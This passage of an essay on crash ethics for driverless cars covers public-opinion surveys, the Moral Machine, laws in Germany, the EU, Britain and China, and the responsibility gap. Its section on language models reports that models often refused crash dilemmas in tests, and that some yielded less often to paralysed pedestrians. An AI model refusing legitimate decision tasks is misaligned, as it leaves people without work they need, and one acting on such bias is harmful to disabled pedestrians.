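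These answers fit the prisoner's dilemma, but participants didn't want the law to solve it. Even when a car could save ten lives by sacrificing its passenger, average agreement with legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a rule meant to save lives could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Templeton's argument about delay supports this warning.

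*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in Britain and Japan, found a similar pattern. Fewer people would consider buying a driverless car with a mandated setting, whichever it was, than one whose setting was unspecified. Most Japanese respondents wanted cars to put pedestrians first, while the British were divided. The researchers conclude that adjustable settings might lead more people to buy the cars and so save the most lives, at least at first. But an unspecified setting isn't the same as an adjustable one, and people may be put off by any reminder that the car might have to choose.

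People in all these surveys answered questions about imaginary purchases, and Bonnefon and colleagues expected attitudes to change. People who hail a driverless taxi don't buy the car or choose how it is programmed, so the predicted loss of buyers is a weaker objection to regulating taxis.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey on the subject was an online game. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each player saw 13 crashes in which a car had to swerve or stay on course, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The crashes varied in nine ways: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, passengers or pedestrians, lawful or unlawful crossing, male or female, fit or unfit, high or low social status, and swerving or staying on course.

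Because several of these varied at once, the researchers used a statistical method to isolate the effect of each. Their score for age was 0.49, meaning the probability of sparing the younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older ones, or roughly 75 per cent against 25. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status.

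The preferences also varied by region. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Players from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of people crossing illegally.

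The players had chosen to take part and weren't representative of their countries. The game also told them exactly who everyone was and who would die, which no car could know.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) raise a different objection, that players could not say a feature shouldn't count. They randomly divided 2,352 people in Britain and the United States into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, whether to program cars to kill men to save women or kill women to save men, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women. The other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9 per cent did. About 80 per cent wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

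In a reply printed with the article, the designers of the Moral Machine point out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, and that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy and attract fewer votes. Bigman and Gray had tested a version in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender.

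The designers also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who had adjusted sliders after the game to show how much each factor should matter. Most players kept a preference for the young, but on social status the most common answer moved to the midpoint, which meant equal treatment. This is useful evidence, but the sliders started at positions that the software had estimated from each player's earlier choices. For at least one factor, only about a third of the players moved the slider, so some of the apparent agreement may come from players who left it where it started.

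"Treat equally" is ambiguous too. It could mean ignoring age when estimating harm, tossing a coin, or giving everybody the same chance of survival, and these policies can send the car in different directions.

### Why preferences don't settle what is right

The disagreement over age shows that the answer can depend on how the researcher asks the question. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would first have to decide which question to rely on, and it could not use a survey to make that decision.

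Preferences can also be unjust. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the game made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might show a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build the bias into cars. If we disregard a racial preference because it is unfair, then a preference for saving fit or rich people needs a justification other than its popularity. The players who dropped their preference for high-status characters when they saw it on a slider seem to have agreed.

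A majority may also want to put the risk on somebody else. In the surveys of buyers, some people approved of others having cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but preferred a different kind for themselves. Counting such preferences would give the most protection to the group with the most votes, and non-drivers could easily lose.

Public opinion is still relevant. Philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases, as Foot and Thomson did in the trolley problem. Public views can expose a principle that nobody could live with. They also matter for legitimacy, because people have some claim to a say in the risks they run. Awad and colleagues think policymakers should know what the public thinks, but should not treat it as the main judge of policy. A government that decides not to favour children, for instance, should expect to have to explain that decision after a crash. *Goodness behind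 a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in simulated traffic, notes that some researchers now favour hybrid methods that combine lay intuitions with expert judgement. That seems sensible, provided that the experts have to give reasons when they overrule the public.

### Language models and the same dilemmas

Some developers want to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to help cars make decisions, so researchers have given these models written versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), covers 52 models, most of which answered at least 10,000 scenarios.

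Many models shared the human preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but applied them more rigidly. Versions of GPT-4 scored above 0.9 on both, while people scored about 0.6. Updates could also reverse a preference. An early version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers with a score of 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. If a carmaker had built such a model into its software, the update would have changed whom its cars protected, possibly without anyone deciding that it should.

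Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to 75 model configurations. Larger models were closer to the human averages, but progress was slow. The distance D fell with model size S roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

so a model ten times larger was about 21 per cent closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, especially the small ones.

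It isn't clear that a model closer to the human average is better. The human score of 0.49 for age partly reflects disagreement between people. A model could match it by sparing the older person in about a quarter of cases, roughly at random, which would hardly be a moral principle. Distance from the human average measures how closely a model resembles a self-selected group of players, including their bias towards people of high status, though Takemoto treats it as a measure of moral judgement.

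The scores may not reflect stable preferences either. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier test on a small Llama 2 model. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of its preferences reversed, and it picked (B) nearly every time it gave a valid answer. That model is several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Researchers should still vary the labels and their order before they attribute a moral view to any model.

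Models also differ from people in how they handle doubt. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer crash dilemmas in initial tests. Refusing is useless for a car that will hit something anyway. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models and people the option of a coin flip when two patients needed the same organ, and the models chose it far less often than people did.

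Bias in ordinary driving may matter more than any of this, because cars meet pedestrians constantly. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, wrote 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross, then added personal details and changed nothing else. A small model, Qwen-3, chose to stop in 92 per cent of cases when the description gave no gender, in 61 per cent when the pedestrian was female, and in only 10 per cent when the pedestrian was paralysed. Three other models nearly always stopped for most groups, but also stopped least often for paralysed pedestrians. These were general-purpose models answering written questions, not the software of any car on the road. Still, nobody had chosen yielding less to disabled people as a principle, and a company that tested only rare crash dilemmas would have missed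 this bias.

### What the law requires

Germany was the first country to issue official guidelines for these choices, when a government-appointed ethics commission published 20 rules in 2017. Under the rules, cars should be designed so that dilemmas don't arise. If one does arise, human life comes before animals and property. The rules forbid distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, and they forbid offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who aren't involved. In an emergency, the car must reach a safe condition without human help.

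The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries are in tension. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a general policy, adopted before anyone knows who will benefit, from a calculation about identified people at the scene. But a car that follows the general policy must still count the people in front of it. Awad and colleagues read the rules as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice the few for the many.

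Germany's 2021 statute on autonomous driving turned part of this into binding law. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The statute doesn't include the commission's rule about people who aren't involved, and doesn't specify whether the system may consider how many people are at risk. A car that can't continue must stop in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on, and a human technical supervisor must be able to switch the system off. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles similarly bans weighing lives by personal characteristics, and also bans putting passengers above people outside the vehicle.

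Other authorities rely on a general standard of driving. The UN regulation, for example, compares automated driving with that of a competent human. Countries can object to that regulation until late January 2027. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

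China's rules come from several ministries and cities. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation requires a driverless car to reduce the danger after a fault, for example by switching on its warning lights and parking out of the way, or by letting a person take over remotely. National guidelines for transport services from 2023 require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Waymo has far fewer remote assistants per car, though they do a different job.

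| Rules | Unavoidable collisions | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 | No choice by personal features; no sacrifice of the uninvolved | Reach a safe condition without human help |
| German statute, 2021 | Human life first; no weighing of lives by personal characteristics | Stop in the safest possible place |
| EU regulation, 2022 | The same ban on weighing; passengers don't come first | Reach a minimal risk condition |
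| UN regulation, approved 2026 | At least as good as a competent human | Reduce the risk and stop; the place is left open |
| British Act, 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Cope safely if a person doesn't take over when asked |
| Shenzhen regulation, 2022 | No ranking of victims | Warn others, move out of the way, slow down or allow remote control |

None of these rules fully decides the case of the car with failed brakes, which must endanger two pedestrians, a cyclist or its passenger. The German commission's rules come closest, because they protect the cyclist, who isn't involved, and probably favour steering into the wall if travelling in the car counts as helping to create the risk. The statute leaves all three options open and forbids only certain reasons for choosing between them. Comparing the car with a careful and competent driver doesn't help much, because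 two such drivers might well steer in different directions.

It is still worthwhile to forbid bad reasons for choosing whom to protect. A parliament can't list every possible crash, but it can stop a manufacturer from ranking people by age or putting its customers first. It also has an authority that a carmaker or a survey lacks, because the people at risk can vote it out.

### The responsibility gap

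Suppose a driverless car kills somebody in a way nobody foresaw. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whom Burton and colleagues quote, argued that for some machines "no one has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. This problem is called the responsibility gap.

The worry rests on two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle. A person must have had relevant control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what was likely to follow. Machine-learning software makes both conditions harder to meet. Passengers aren't driving, and engineers may be unable to predict or explain what the software does on a street where they never tested it. However, ignorance doesn't excuse a person if it comes from negligence.

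One reply is that whoever puts such a machine on the road is responsible because they chose to release it knowing that it would sometimes act in ways they couldn't predict. Many legal systems hold keepers of dangerous animals liable on similar grounds, even if the keeper couldn't have predicted a particular bite. This reasoning works well for deciding who should pay, but it is less convincing as a reason to blame someone, since a company can test thoroughly, make the roads safer overall and still have a fatal crash that no reasonable test would have revealed.

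Defenders of ethics settings reply that a setting turns part of an uncontrolled event into somebody's decision. They compare it to a lightning rod. Before lightning rods were invented, nobody was responsible for deaths by lightning, but now a builder who leaves out a required rod is responsible. If a town reasonably decides that storms are too rare to require rods, and lightning then kills somebody, there may again be nobody to blame. By the same reasoning, a society that doesn't require manufacturers to consider how their cars distribute harm itself helps create the gap in responsibility.

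Settings can narrow the gap only for choices that somebody anticipated. The Cruise car drove off with a pedestrian underneath, which no settings menu would have included as an option. Burton and colleagues' design procedure has a similar limit. It helps manufacturers better understand and control the behaviour they specify, but doesn't cover harm that arises from later events.

Another approach is to compensate victims without first finding someone to blame. Burton and colleagues describe a liability gap, in which the injured person bears the loss because the system is too complex for anyone to establish who was at fault. British law addresses much of this gap by making the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable whether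 or not anyone was negligent.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider whether users should be liable for failing to intervene. They doubt it is fair to blame people for deaths they had no real chance to prevent. They prefer that users share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, since all users create the same kind of risk. Sharing the costs is fair to the unlucky user, but it can't replace an investigation. If every claim is paid promptly and nobody asks what went wrong, the manufacturer has less reason to fix it.

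### Whether choosing in advance makes the chooser answerable

A person can be answerable for a decision, meaning they owe others an explanation, without being to blame for it. A surgeon whose patient dies after a well-judged operation owes the family an explanation but has done nothing wrong. Someone who chooses a principle for a car in advance seems to be at least answerable for that choice because, as Nyholm and Smids pointed out, that person can't use panic as an excuse.

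How much more it creates depends on why the person died. Suppose the car with failed brakes kills the cyclist because its maker had told it to protect passengers first. The death is then a foreseeable result of the principle, which the maker has to defend. If the maker had instead told the car to minimise harm, and the car hit the wall and killed its passenger, the maker would still have to defend the principle, but it might have a good defence, particularly if it had told passengers about the rule beforehand.

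Now suppose the car kills the cyclist because its software mistook the bicycle for a road sign. The principle had little to do with the death, so an inquiry should focus on the sensors and testing. The maker may be just as responsible as before, but for a different decision. If no reasonable test could have found the error, there may be nobody to blame, and the responsibility gap remains in such cases.

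Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of an algorithm is to blame for what it does. A buyer who picks "protect the passengers" knows that strangers may suffer for it, and so bears some responsibility. But that doesn't reduce the maker's share, because the maker offered the option and worked out how the car would carry it out. Otherwise, manufacturers could avoid blame simply by giving buyers a choice. The buyer also knows much less than the maker, who alone can say whether "protect the passengers" means a slight preference between two equal risks or driving into a crowd to avoid a broken arm.

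When the law sets the principle, legislators answer for the principle and the maker answers for applying it properly. In Britain, the person behind the wheel will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and the company responsible for the system will answer to the regulator instead. That division makes sense only if investigators can tell a bad principle from a bad estimate, so the car has to record what it detected, which options it compared and which rule it used to choose between them.
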